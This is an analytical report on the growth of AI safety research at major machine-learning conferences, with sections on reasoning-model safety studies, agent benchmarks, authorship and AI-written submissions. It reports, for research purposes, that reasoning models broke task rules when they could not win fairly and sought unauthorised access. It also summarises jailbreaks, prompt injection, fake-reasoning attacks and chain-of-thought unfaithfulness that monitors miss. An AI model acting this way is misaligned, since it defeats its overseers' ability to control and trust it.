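The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which has the latest deadline of the three conferences, so the 2026 papers were submitted earlier, on average, than a full year's would be. Weighted by the number of accepted papers, the average deadline for 2025 papers was in early February 2025. For 2026 papers it was in late November 2025, assuming ICLR and ICML supplied equal numbers. Safety's share therefore rose 2.3 points in less than ten months, or about 2.8 points a year, compared with 2.0 points a year over the previous interval.

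This is the best sign of a speed-up in the conference data, but it is weak. It would only return growth to roughly the pace of 2023 to 2024, when the deadlines were about a year apart and safety's share rose 2.6 points. It also assumes that the share rises steadily between deadlines within a year, but the tracker's builders describe the shares at the three conferences as similar.

The NeurIPS papers could change the result. In the two earlier scenarios, where 6% or 10% of NeurIPS papers are about safety, the gain for all of 2026 would be 1.5 or 2.8 points. The NeurIPS share would have to reach nearly 11% for the gain to exceed what chance could produce. Splitting the tracker's public data by conference would also help, because it would give eight dated points from 2024 to 2026 instead of three yearly averages.

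### Bigger conferences swell the raw counts

Raw counts of safety papers make the change look much more dramatic, partly because the conferences were also growing. In the tracker, the count rose by 269 from 2023 to 2024 and by 374 from 2024 to 2025, which looks like acceleration. If safety had kept its 2023 share, conference growth alone would have raised the count from 101 in 2023 to 136 in 2024. If it had kept its 2024 share, the count would have risen from 370 in 2024 to 509 in 2025.

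| Period | Rise in safety papers | From bigger conferences | From a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 269 | 35 | 234 |
| 2024 to 2025 | 374 | 139 | 235 |

Safety's larger share added almost the same amount of growth in both years. The apparent acceleration comes entirely from the size of the conferences.

The effect is larger in 2026. ICLR and ICML together accepted 11,979 papers, about 70% more than the 7,033 that Silva and Oduro collected from them for 2025. If safety's share at these two conferences in 2025 matched its overall share, they published about 427 safety papers that year, compared with 999 in 2026. About 300 of the 572 additional papers would have appeared even if safety's share had not changed. The conferences accepted between 20% and 30% of submissions throughout, so they grew mainly because researchers submitted more papers, some partly written by AI.

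Safety's share of AI papers only measures whether safety grew faster than the rest of AI research, however. Reasoning models also led to papers on training better reasoners, making them cheaper and applying them to mathematics. If reasoning models drew new people into safety and the rest of AI research at the same rate, the number of safety papers would have jumped while the share stayed the same.

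### Why the share jumped before reasoning models

The most natural explanation for the 2024 jump is ChatGPT, and the deadlines fit it. The 2024 deadlines for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS fell about 10, 14 and 18 months after its release. If the 2023 deadlines fell in the same months as later ones, ICLR 2023 closed before the release, ICML 2023 about two months after it and NeurIPS 2023 about six months after it. In that case, only some 2023 authors had time to respond to ChatGPT, just as only some 2025 authors had time to respond to o1‑preview, and 2024 was the first year in which every author did.

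The change after ChatGPT gives a rough standard for judging the response to reasoning models. In the first full year after ChatGPT's release, the yearly gain in safety's share rose from 0.6 to 2.6 points. In the first full year after o1‑preview, it rose from 1.9 to 2.3 points, a much smaller increase.

The availability of ChatGPT and its rivals could by itself have produced that effect. A researcher with a web browser could now find a chatbot's failures by typing prompts into it, then publish a way to cause or prevent them. Silva and Oduro connect the change in safety's topics with the deployment of chat models, since work on attacking the models, training them to behave and filtering their answers grew as they were deployed. Part of the jump may also be relabelling by researchers who moved their attacks from image classifiers to chat models.

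Chat models also turned one safety technique into ordinary engineering. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and it is a large part of what makes a chatbot polite and useful. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a data-based history of the field, preprints on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. The conference counts therefore depend on which of these papers are still classified as safety research. Most would probably fall under alignment training, which makes up about a fifth of the tracker's safety papers. If the classifier labels RLHF papers as safety research too readily, some of the rise since 2023 reflects the popularity of a training method rather than a growing concern with safety.

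Public attention is another possible explanation. Well-known researchers began warning in the press during 2023 that AI could cause human extinction or replace people as the most intelligent beings on Earth. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton making such warnings, and note that the timing of the jump is consistent with accounts that date safety's institutional rise to 2023. The warnings could have led doctoral students to choose safety or reviewers to take it more seriously. A burst of alarm would normally fade, but the share kept rising by about two points a year. Attention could explain that lasting rise only if it had led to something durable, such as grants and jobs.

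*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that funding for AI governance work grew from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and says that governance "exploded after ChatGPT". These two figures do not show how much of the increase came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Governance grants also cannot directly account for many conference papers, since only 26 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers are about policy and governance. Funding for technical work could matter far more, but these figures do not cover it.

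The conferences seem to have followed researchers into safety. ICML's 2024 call for papers listed accountability, causality, fairness, privacy and robustness as examples of "trustworthy machine learning". The 2025 call added interpretability and safety, after the jump.

I find the availability of chat models the most convincing of these causes, because the share kept rising as companies released new models, while a passing scare should have worn off. But all of the causes arrived within about a year of one another, so yearly data cannot separate their effects.

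### What a steady climb can and cannot show

If safety's share has risen because each new generation of models gives safety researchers something new to study, reasoning models may have filled that role in 2025. The share would then have risen steadily even though reasoning models contributed to the increase. Estimating their contribution requires an assumption about what the share would have been without them, and the estimate depends entirely on that assumption.

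If safety's share had kept gaining 2.6 points a year, as it did just before o1‑preview, it would have reached 9.4% in 2026, or about 1,128 safety papers at ICLR and ICML. The tracker lists 999. On that assumption, reasoning models would appear to have reduced the number of safety papers by about 130, perhaps by drawing researchers into capabilities work.

Suppose instead that the boost from ChatGPT would have faded, with the gain in share halving each year. The share would then have reached only 6.1%, or about 734 papers, and reasoning models could account for some 265 more. This assumption is quite plausible, since a new subject often grows quickly at first and then levels off. The yearly counts don't favour either assumption.

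The tracker's four data points from 2023 to 2026 are also too few to detect a bend in the trend. A line that bends after 2024 has three unknowns (its starting level and its slopes before and after the bend), which leaves only one point to check the fit. Earlier years don't help much, because growth before ChatGPT followed a different pattern. The data can rule out a jump as large as the one in 2024, but a moderate speed-up, such as half a percentage point a year, could easily go undetected.

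The figures cannot reflect any response to the events of mid-2026. The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure both came in July, more than five months after the last deadline in the tracker's data and more than two months after submissions to NeurIPS 2026 closed. ICLR 2027 was the first of these conferences with a deadline after the incidents, on 25 September 2026. Researchers submitting to it had eight weeks from Anthropic's disclosure, more than the 19 days that ICLR authors had with o1‑preview but still very little time for a new experiment. ICML 2027 accepts papers until 22 January and plans to announce decisions on 3 May, so a clear effect on accepted papers is unlikely to show before then.

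## What do the new papers study, and who writes them?

University researchers began testing the safety of reasoning models within weeks of getting one they could inspect. One group posted a safety assessment of DeepSeek‑R1 in February 2025, a month after its release, and another posted a survey of the new literature in April. The two conference counts exclude nearly all of this work because it appeared in workshops, journals and smaller proceedings. Most safety papers in the main tracks are about how models work inside, how to train them to behave and how to attack them. Most also have no visible link to organisations that specialise in AI safety.

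### Subjects at the main conferences

The tracker assigns each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. Silva and Oduro use almost the same list but add two subfields, which appear under "everything else" in the table.

| Subfield | What it covers | Tracker, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works inside | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as people intend | 457 | 398 |
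| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model on purpose to find its failures | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Helping people judge AI work they cannot check unaided | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack | 55 | 11 |
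| Monitoring | Watching a model's behaviour or reasoning for signs of trouble | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from several AI systems interacting | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 | 37 |
| Control | Preventing harm even if a model is trying to cause it | 9 | 2 |
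| Biorisk | Help with biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| Everything else | Policy, forecasting, auditing and other topics | 41 | 135 |

The four largest subfields make up 73% of the safety papers in the tracker and 78% of those in Silva and Oduro's count. Research on attacks is split differently between red-teaming and adversarial robustness in the two counts, but together these subfields total 584 papers in the tracker and 549 in Silva and Oduro's count.

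Neither list has a category for reasoning models or agents. A paper on attacking DeepSeek-R1 goes under red-teaming, along with papers on attacking 2023 chatbots, so the table cannot show how many researchers switched to the new systems.

Monitoring, scheming and control are the subfields closest to reasoning models and agents, because they deal mainly with systems that reason at length or act on their own. The tracker found 96 papers in these three subfields, or 4.1% of its safety papers, while Silva and Oduro found 34, or 1.6%. The tracker covers fewer conferences but includes 2026, so many of the additional papers may be from that year, which would suggest a response to the new systems. But different classification prompts could also explain the gap, and checking this would require the tracker's published yearly data.

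Silva and Oduro also report that interpretability, which they group with monitoring, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Work on attacking, defending, training and evaluating models rose from 18% to 60%, and agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. They link these changes to the spread of chat models.

These percentages are easy to misread because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. Interpretability and monitoring lost share even though it grew from 19 papers to about 417, because work on attacks, defences, training and evaluation grew from 6 papers to about 770. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers. The tracker's builders instead describe adversarial robustness as the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, with interpretability overtaking it in 2023. The rule that puts robustness of image classifiers in another class probably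 explains some of the disagreement.

The shift is therefore consistent with a response to language models in general, but figures for only 2020 and 2025 cannot show whether it sped up after o1‑preview.

### Studies of DeepSeek‑R1 and how soon they came

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024 but kept its reasoning chains and training method private. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that this prevented the wider research community from studying reasoning models in depth. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and let users read its reasoning, so that month is a fairer starting point for most academic work than September 2024.

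Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) were among the quickest to respond, with *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. The team included researchers from UC Santa Cruz, UC Berkeley and Cisco. They ran OpenAI's o3‑mini and open reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, through established safety tests, then tried prompt injection and jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model break its own rules. The open models did markedly worse than o3‑mini on both the tests and the attacks. R1's reasoning was also more of a safety concern than its final answers, so checking only the answer could miss harmful material that the user had already read.

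Zhou and colleagues posted the study in February 2025, presented it as a poster at an ICML workshop that summer and published it in the proceedings of a language-processing conference in Mumbai in December. These dates were about one, six and eleven months after R1's release.

Marjanović and colleagues, most of them at McGill University and the Mila institute in Montreal, took a broader approach, studying how R1 structures its reasoning, what happens when it reasons for longer, and how it handles moral questions in different languages. They also compared its safety with that of DeepSeek‑V3, which DeepSeek built from the same base model but without the reasoning training. R1 was more likely than V3 to give harmful answers, and the jailbreaks it wrote worked on other models that their developers had trained to refuse. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing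 two companies' models would, although the rest of R1's and V3's training differed too.

*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature into risks in normal use, deliberate attacks and defences. The survey came from the National University of Singapore and three partners, including the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI. Its sections on risks and attacks cite at least two dozen works dated 2025, although it appeared in April of that year. Some of the attacks in the survey would make little sense against an ordinary chatbot. In an overthinking attack, for example, someone plants a puzzle in the input so that the model wastes computing power on it. Another attack inserts fake reasoning steps, and according to the survey it cut refusal rates from 98% to below 2% on models including o1, o3 and R1.

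| Study | First posted | Months after R1 | Peer-reviewed version | Months after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | February 2025 | 1 | IJCNLP‑AACL, December 2025 | 11 |
| Wang and colleagues | April 2025 | 3 | Findings of EMNLP, November 2025 | 10 |
| Marjanović and colleagues | April 2025 | 3 | *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | – |

The lags match the academic calendar well, but neither conference count includes any of the three papers. The tracker covers none of the venues in the table. Silva and Oduro cover EMNLP, but they exclude its Findings volume, which publishes papers that reviewers rated as sound but did not select for the main conference. They also leave out journals and the Mumbai conference. The Montreal study might not have counted even in a covered venue, because safety is only one of its subjects.

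### Whether the written reasoning is faithful

Reading a model's chain of thought is a useful safety check only if the text is faithful. Researchers already had a test for faithfulness when reasoning models arrived. They add a cue to a question, such as a hint that favours one answer. When the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied the test to three reasoning models with seven types of cue. Chua and Evans both belong to the research group Truthful AI, and Evans also works at UC Berkeley. When a cue had influenced the answer, R1 acknowledged it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Someone monitoring R1 would still have missed the cue's influence in about four cases out of ten. Chua and Evans also warn that the test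 measures only one aspect of faithfulness.

Their preprint is dated January 2025, the month R1 came out. They may have added the R1 results in a later version, though, so the date doesn't show that those results came within days of the release.

Two papers from March 2026, *Lie to Me* and *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, were still studying the question more than a year later. *Lie to Me* cites at least five studies with R1 or reasoning models in their titles. Both papers cite research arguing that measured faithfulness depends on how researchers classify the model's text, so a figure like 59% could change with the method.

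Some interpretability researchers switched to the new models without changing fields. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, a June 2025 preprint, examines what happens inside models as they reason. It uses two small models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, with about 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. The full R1 has 671 billion, more than most university groups can easily run. Such a paper would probably be classed as interpretability in both conference counts, like the work on earlier models.

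The fastest studies reused tests from the chatbot period, while new tests took longer. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that existing methods miss some of the risks, including attacks on the chain of thought and prompts that make a model reason wastefully. Their test covers truthfulness, safety and efficiency. The full paper appeared at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, but neither count includes that year's conference.

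### Safety tests for agents

Agents are harder to date because companies released them over many months, but the tests for them followed a sequence. OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), measures whether an agent can complete jobs on a desktop computer. In 2025, OS‑Harm and RiOSWorld added hostile conditions such as malicious requests, phishing and prompt injection. OSGuard, from June 2026, tests for damage an agent does while carrying out a harmless request.

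*OSGuard* studies this in two ways. It tests whether a safety filter can correctly judge a single proposed action, and it modifies OSWorld tasks so that an agent could finish the job while breaking a safety constraint. The evaluators then check the state of the computer rather than relying on the agent's account, which could look fine even after the agent had deleted the wrong folder.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. Each test pairs a harmful goal with a series of operations that look legitimate one at a time, and the agent has to notice that together they lead to harm. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, failed 73.63% of the time when it ran on Alibaba's Qwen3‑Coder model. Feng and colleagues conclude that aligning the model alone does not make an agent reliably safe.

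These benchmarks are weaker evidence of a university response than the R1 studies, since companies also write many like them. But they show that by spring 2026 researchers had moved beyond testing whether agents obey harmful requests.

### Little on catastrophic risk, and the charge of relabelling

Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) were about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. They conclude that the catastrophic risks cited in public to justify the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research.

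The tracker's figure for the same four subfields is 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%, which is three times as high but still small. How badly this reflects on the field depends on what counts as work on catastrophic risk. Many researchers who study interpretability or scalable oversight hope to make a dangerous future model easier to detect or supervise. Adding scalable oversight, monitoring and model organisms (models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it) raises the share to 7.4% in Silva and Oduro's data and 13.9% in the tracker's. Adding interpretability would raise it much further, but would also count papers that may have been written for other purposes.

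Critics also argue that researchers can relabel ordinary machine-learning work as safety. Better-behaved models are also better products, so researchers can present almost any improvement in following instructions as alignment work. Partly for this reason, Silva and Oduro keep reliability in a separate class. They cite *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper on whether safety benchmarks measure progress in safety. They also report that 37% of the safety papers describe no harm in their abstracts.

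Their second-stage check removes papers in which safety is only a side note, and its results give some evidence against relabelling as the source of growth. Judging by the shares before and after the check, about a quarter of the candidates passed in 2020 and more than three-quarters in 2025. If growth had come mainly from authors adding a token mention of safety, the pass rate should have fallen. But a paper would still pass if its author rewrote the abstract to make safety sound like the main goal.

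I think relabelling probably explains some of the rise in papers on alignment training, where commercial and safety aims overlap most. It is a poor explanation for work on topics such as faithfulness, which offers no obvious product improvement.

Another problem is that few of the papers use evidence from deployed systems. In Silva and Oduro's data, about 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, while 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit one. This gap may matter more for agents than for chatbots, because the damage an agent can do depends on the files, accounts and permissions it has in a real workplace.

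Defenders of the field reply that workshops, preprints and reports contain much of the missing work. The tracker's builders say this about their own data, and the R1 papers support it. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites five studies from early 2025 in its section on misbehaviour by agents. One found that o1‑preview and R1 often broke the rules of a task when they judged that they could not win fairly. Another reported that o1 was more likely than models trained with RLHF to seek things like unauthorised access to achieve its goals. By comparison, Silva and Oduro found 14 main-track papers on scheming and deception across ten conferences in six years.

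But nobody has counted how much research on catastrophic risk exists outside the main tracks, or how much of it comes from universities. Many of these preprints have also not been peer reviewed. The reply shows that the research exists but concedes that little of it has reached the venues that matter most for an academic career.

### Authors outside the safety organisations

In 2019, five of the tracker's nine safety papers had a listed safety organisation or funder behind them. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or 16%. These organisations produced far more papers than before, but other researchers' output grew faster.

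The tracker's builders worked this out by searching each paper's first page and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, a credit or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that led the work. The list includes companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the other 804 papers in 2026 had no detected tie to those companies either.

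Nine papers are too few to start a trend from, so it is better to compare 2026 with all the earlier years combined. The builders found a link in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers for the whole period, which leaves about 450 of some 1,330 papers before 2026, or a third. The proportion then roughly halved in 2026. The builders call the decline slight, so the two totals may not have been counted by exactly the same rule.

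The figure of 150 is a lower bound for several reasons:

- The search can find only organisations on the list.
- It covers first-page affiliations and the opening part of the acknowledgments, so it can miss a mentor credited in an appendix.
- The builders could not retrieve 45 ICML papers, whose titles had changed before publication.

The builders estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for that would raise 150 to about 167, still under 18% of the papers they could read.

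Specialised grants and fellowships therefore cannot directly account for most of the growth. Removing all 150 papers from the 2026 count would leave safety's share of ICLR and ICML papers at 7.1%, still above the 6.1% for all safety papers in 2025. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder, appears in 120 papers over the eight years, about 5% of the total.

Indirect influence is harder to rule out. A fellowship might train someone who later runs a university group, but the fellowship's name would not appear on that group's papers. Safety organisations also publish tests and methods that other researchers use for free.

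Most of the remaining authors are probably university researchers, since universities supply much of the research at these conferences. The tracker can't confirm this, because its builders did not count universities as a group and some authors work for companies that are not on the list. The list also includes an academic institute, Mila, which led 46 safety papers, second to the 48 led by MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The builders note that their method overcounted Mila's papers, since it sometimes credited Mila with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

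It also seems unlikely that many of the newcomers entered safety by working with ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller, who define safety more broadly, found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Researchers could still have moved between the two fields without co-authoring across them.

### Companies and universities compared

Companies have more influence on the subject than one would expect from the number of papers they publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies with six leading American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to help identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. They call all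 of this work "governance", including technical research, so their category is much broader than AI safety in the narrow sense.

Each paper and its citations were split among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI was credited with half the paper and half the citations.

| Papers on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025 | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
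| Papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Citations per paper | 22 | 78 |
| Share about safety and reliability | 12% | 16% |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 217 | 67 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The gap in the number of papers was much smaller, and only Google DeepMind published more than every university. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Academics did nearly all the work on ethics and bias, and wrote 53 papers on misinformation, compared with 8 from the companies.

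Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for part of this pattern, since a company has little reason to publish evidence of harm from its own products. They also point to concern about existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself and away from how people use it. But Silva and Oduro found that papers on catastrophic risk are rare in the conference literature too, which complicates the second explanation. A more straightforward cause is that outside researchers can rarely see companies' records of how people use AI systems, so universities are poorly placed to study harm after release.

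The citation gap calls for some caution because a famous company's paper attracts attention partly because of who published it, and citations favour older work. But Strauss and colleagues note that their dataset lacks the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations, so the data probably understate the companies' lead.

They found little co-authorship between the universities and companies in their sample. Collaboration on safety research looks more common in the tracker. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers but led only 42, and the tracker's builders say that company researchers often co-write or mentor work that others lead. The difference may arise because a fellowship project or a paper with a smaller university would not count as collaboration with one of the six.

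The comparison also stops in March 2025, two months after R1 was released, so it describes how work was divided when universities began studying reasoning models and cannot show whether the new models changed that division.

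## How fast have safety preprints and submissions grown, and how many are AI-written?

No reliable monthly or quarterly count of AI safety preprints exists for 2023 to 2026, so the conference counts can't be checked against arXiv, the free server where AI researchers usually post their work first. Submissions are easier to measure and have grown very quickly. An interpretability workshop received 320 papers for its 2025 edition and 801 for the next one, seven months later. AI tools could plausibly account for between an eighth and three-quarters of that increase. They probably explain much less of the rise in safety papers accepted at the main conferences.

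### Existing counts of safety preprints

The largest count comes from ETO, which defines safety broadly, including any research that helps AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. From 2019 to 2024, ETO found 11,829 English-language safety articles with an author at an American organisation, or 21% of the world total, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, or 12%. These figures imply about 56,000 articles worldwide. The tracker found 585 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in the same six years. American output in ETO's count grew 66% over the period and Chinese output 365%, while the tracker's yearly count rose from 9 to 370.

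ETO's count of safety articles, which is not limited to arXiv, ends in 2024, so it cannot show a response to reasoning models. It does suggest that universities do much of the work when safety is defined broadly. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most articles, and Tsinghua University came fifth.

Another database started from about 350 known safety papers. Its builder collected some 8,000 papers that cite at least three of them, then had Anthropic's model Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. This is a good way to find papers, but it probably overstates growth by missing more early papers than late ones, since a paper from 2021 could cite only those of the 350 that already existed.

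Counts of a single safety topic have a different problem, because the topic can turn into ordinary engineering, as RLHF did. The tracker's builders publish an experimental trend line for arXiv but still list a proper extension to preprints as future work.

### Total AI submissions on arXiv

Totals are much easier to find. arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) gives a total of 2,980,812 papers on all subjects from August 1991 to 12 March 2026, with a figure for every month. For AI alone, the company blog MoClaw counted 17,635 papers in four arXiv categories in 2018 and 114,888 in 2025, an average growth of 31% a year. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together grew by 29% a year between 2019 and 2025.

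MoClaw also counted 147,565 papers in the latest twelve months, 28% more than in 2025. The two periods overlap, so the increase took at most nine months, equivalent to 40% a year or more. The count is only a rough guide, because MoClaw describes it as covering three categories in one place and four in another.

Since arXiv and the conferences grew at similar rates, safety's share of preprints under a narrow definition may well have followed its share of conference papers, with each rise coming some months earlier. Under a broad definition, the share probably rose less. *Brainrot* (2026), which counts safety broadly at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences, puts it at about 9% of papers in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Generative AI's share rose from about 15% to 50% over the same years.

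### What a sound series would need

A monthly count of arXiv preprints has to use the date of each paper's first version. arXiv time-stamps every version, and a careless search returns the latest date, so old papers revised this spring look new and create a false surge. The Substack writer paulgp gives this warning about economics papers. With correct dates, the number of economics papers grew by 14% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 19% a year from 2024 to 2026.

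The physics blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026) at first reported a near doubling of papers in theoretical high-energy physics, until a commenter pointed out the same mistake. Counted by original submission date, January papers rose 13%, from 544 in 2025 to 617 in 2026.

The rest of the requirements follow from problems that the existing counts have run into:

- One model, with one fixed prompt, should classify every paper in the AI categories, as Silva and Oduro did for conferences. For 2025 alone that means reading about 115,000 abstracts, twice the tracker's whole collection.
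- The abstract should come from the first version, because authors may add a newer model when they revise.
- The total should count each paper once. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* for computer science include papers that authors filed mainly under another subject, and adding up several categories can count the same paper repeatedly.
- Human readers should check a sample from every year, since safety vocabulary changes.
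- Reviews and position papers (papers that argue for a view) need a separate line.

Since 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken reviews and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). Under this rule, the survey of reasoning-model safety by Wang and colleagues would have had to wait for acceptance before it could appear as a preprint. A count that ignored the change could make it look as if safety preprints slowed in late 2025 when authors were only posting some of them later.

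With such a series, researchers could see whether the line bends after September 2024 or January 2025, which yearly conference data cannot show.

### More interest or more papers per person

Even a perfect count of papers would not measure interest directly. Leaving co-authors aside, the count is a product:

papers = authors × papers per author

If 100 doctoral students each write two papers a year, they produce 200. If coding agents let each student write three, the total rises to 300, and the field appears to have grown by half even though no one has joined it.

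A researcher can easily give an agent a question, have it run the experiments and get back a manuscript laid out like a conference paper. ICLR warned in its 2027 submission policies that current systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" for users who cannot check the claims in them. It added that competition for jobs pushes established researchers to use the tools too. Some people also submit several slightly different versions of the same paper, which ICLR says language models can make easier.

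AI can also increase the number of authors. Someone who could never have finished a paper may now submit one, perhaps without understanding the work.

Agents would artificially raise safety's share if safety papers were easier to mass-produce than others, but not if agents raised output equally in every branch of AI. Interpretability is the obvious candidate, because it is the largest safety topic in both conference counts and people can do a lot of it on small models. The chairs of COLM, a language-model conference, used the word "slopterpretability" in a post that ICLR cites when it says AI systems choose poor research questions.

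### A workshop that grew from 143 papers to 801

The best evidence comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, held at ICML 2024, NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2026. After the 2026 workshop, the program chairs analysed all the papers and reviews they had received, partly because they kept reading abstracts three times without understanding the claims.

| Edition | Submissions | With a single author | From people who were first author more than once |
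|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | 143 | about 9% | about 6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 320 | – | – |
| ICML 2026 | 801 | 24% | 19% |

Submissions more than doubled in about 17 months, then more than doubled again in seven. One person was first author on six papers in 2026.

A rough estimate from the table suggests that most of the growth in submissions came from additional people, and only a little from the same people submitting more. In 2026, about 152 submissions came from repeat first authors. If each of those people submitted two or three papers, the workshop had between 700 and 725 different first authors, compared with just under 140 in 2024. The number of first authors rose about fivefold, while submissions rose 5.6-fold.

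Single-author papers account for only a little over a quarter of the 658 papers added between 2024 and 2026. The number of papers with two or more authors rose from about 130 to about 600. But these figures do not show whether a paper came from a new doctoral student in interpretability or from someone new to the field using an AI agent.

Before review, the chairs ran two automatic screens. One flagged abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated, and the other checked bibliographies for nonexistent references. A chair then read every flagged paper. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 without review, and only for incomprehensible abstracts or blatant fabrication.

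To measure AI writing, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector, with free credits from its maker. Pangram splits a paper into chunks and estimates the probability that a language model wrote each one. The chairs flagged chunks that scored above 0.75, and a paper's score was the percentage of its chunks they flagged. A score of 60% therefore means that Pangram rated 60% of the chunks as likely AI-written, not that a language model wrote 60% of the words.

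AI-writing scores rose from edition to edition. Acceptance fell as the score rose, and heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often than papers that read as human. More than 90% of the spotlight papers, which the workshop singled out as best, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the highest scores. Even light peer review removed a lot of this material, though the chairs also accepted papers beyond their 200 or so poster places as virtual posters.

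Reviewers were using AI too. In 2024 almost every review was classified as human-written. By 2026 half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout. Heavily AI-written papers received an average recommendation of 3.82 from AI-written reviews and 3.08 from human-written ones. The chairs compared both kinds of review for 24 of these papers, and the AI-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. If AI-written reviews keep favoring these papers, acceptance will become a weaker filter.

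### What the detector can and cannot show

Pangram detects a style of writing, so its scores don't show who had the idea, ran the experiments or checked the results. A paper will pass if an agent did all the research and a person wrote it up by hand, and Pangram may flag careful authors who had a model rewrite their English. The link between high scores and rejection is also hard to interpret, since reviewers may have marked papers down for sounding like AI.

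NeurIPS (2026) tested the detector more closely for its position paper track, which had banned AI writing beyond copy-editing. The detector flagged less than half the text in each of 159 papers from FAccT 2022, which predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Number tested | At least half flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
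| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% |

Pangram's results depend heavily on chunk length. With chunks of about 100 words instead of the default 250 to 350, the share of 2026 position papers with at least 90% of their text flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter chunks also missed more AI text, since none of ten papers written by ChatGPT scored 100%. In a separate test on ten short passages, Pangram never flagged proofreading, light copy-editing, or passages in which AI had written 20% or less. Ten passages are too few to establish an error rate, but the jump between 2025 and 2026 in both NeurIPS tracks is far too large for detector errors to explain.

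### Quotas and rules on AI text

Journals and conferences have responded partly by limiting how many papers each person can submit. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) designed its quotas with a 13-fold rise in single-author papers within a year in mind. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, each author has a yearly quota, and papers with more authors use less of it. A single-author paper uses half the quota and a nine-author paper uses a ninth, so a researcher could submit one of the first kind and four of the second. Reviewers and editors get double the quota, and desk-rejected papers still count toward it. Authors may use language models but take full responsibility for the text.

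ICLR 2027 limits each author to 20 submissions. This will change little, because fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded that number in 2026. Another new rule, which allows each author only one submission on which no author is qualified to review for the conference, matters more. About 20% of ICLR 2026 submissions had no qualified author, and roughly 40% of those included someone who had submitted several such papers, so the rule affects up to 8% of submissions. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these papers in 2026 and accepted the rest at about half the usual rate, though it stresses that some were excellent.

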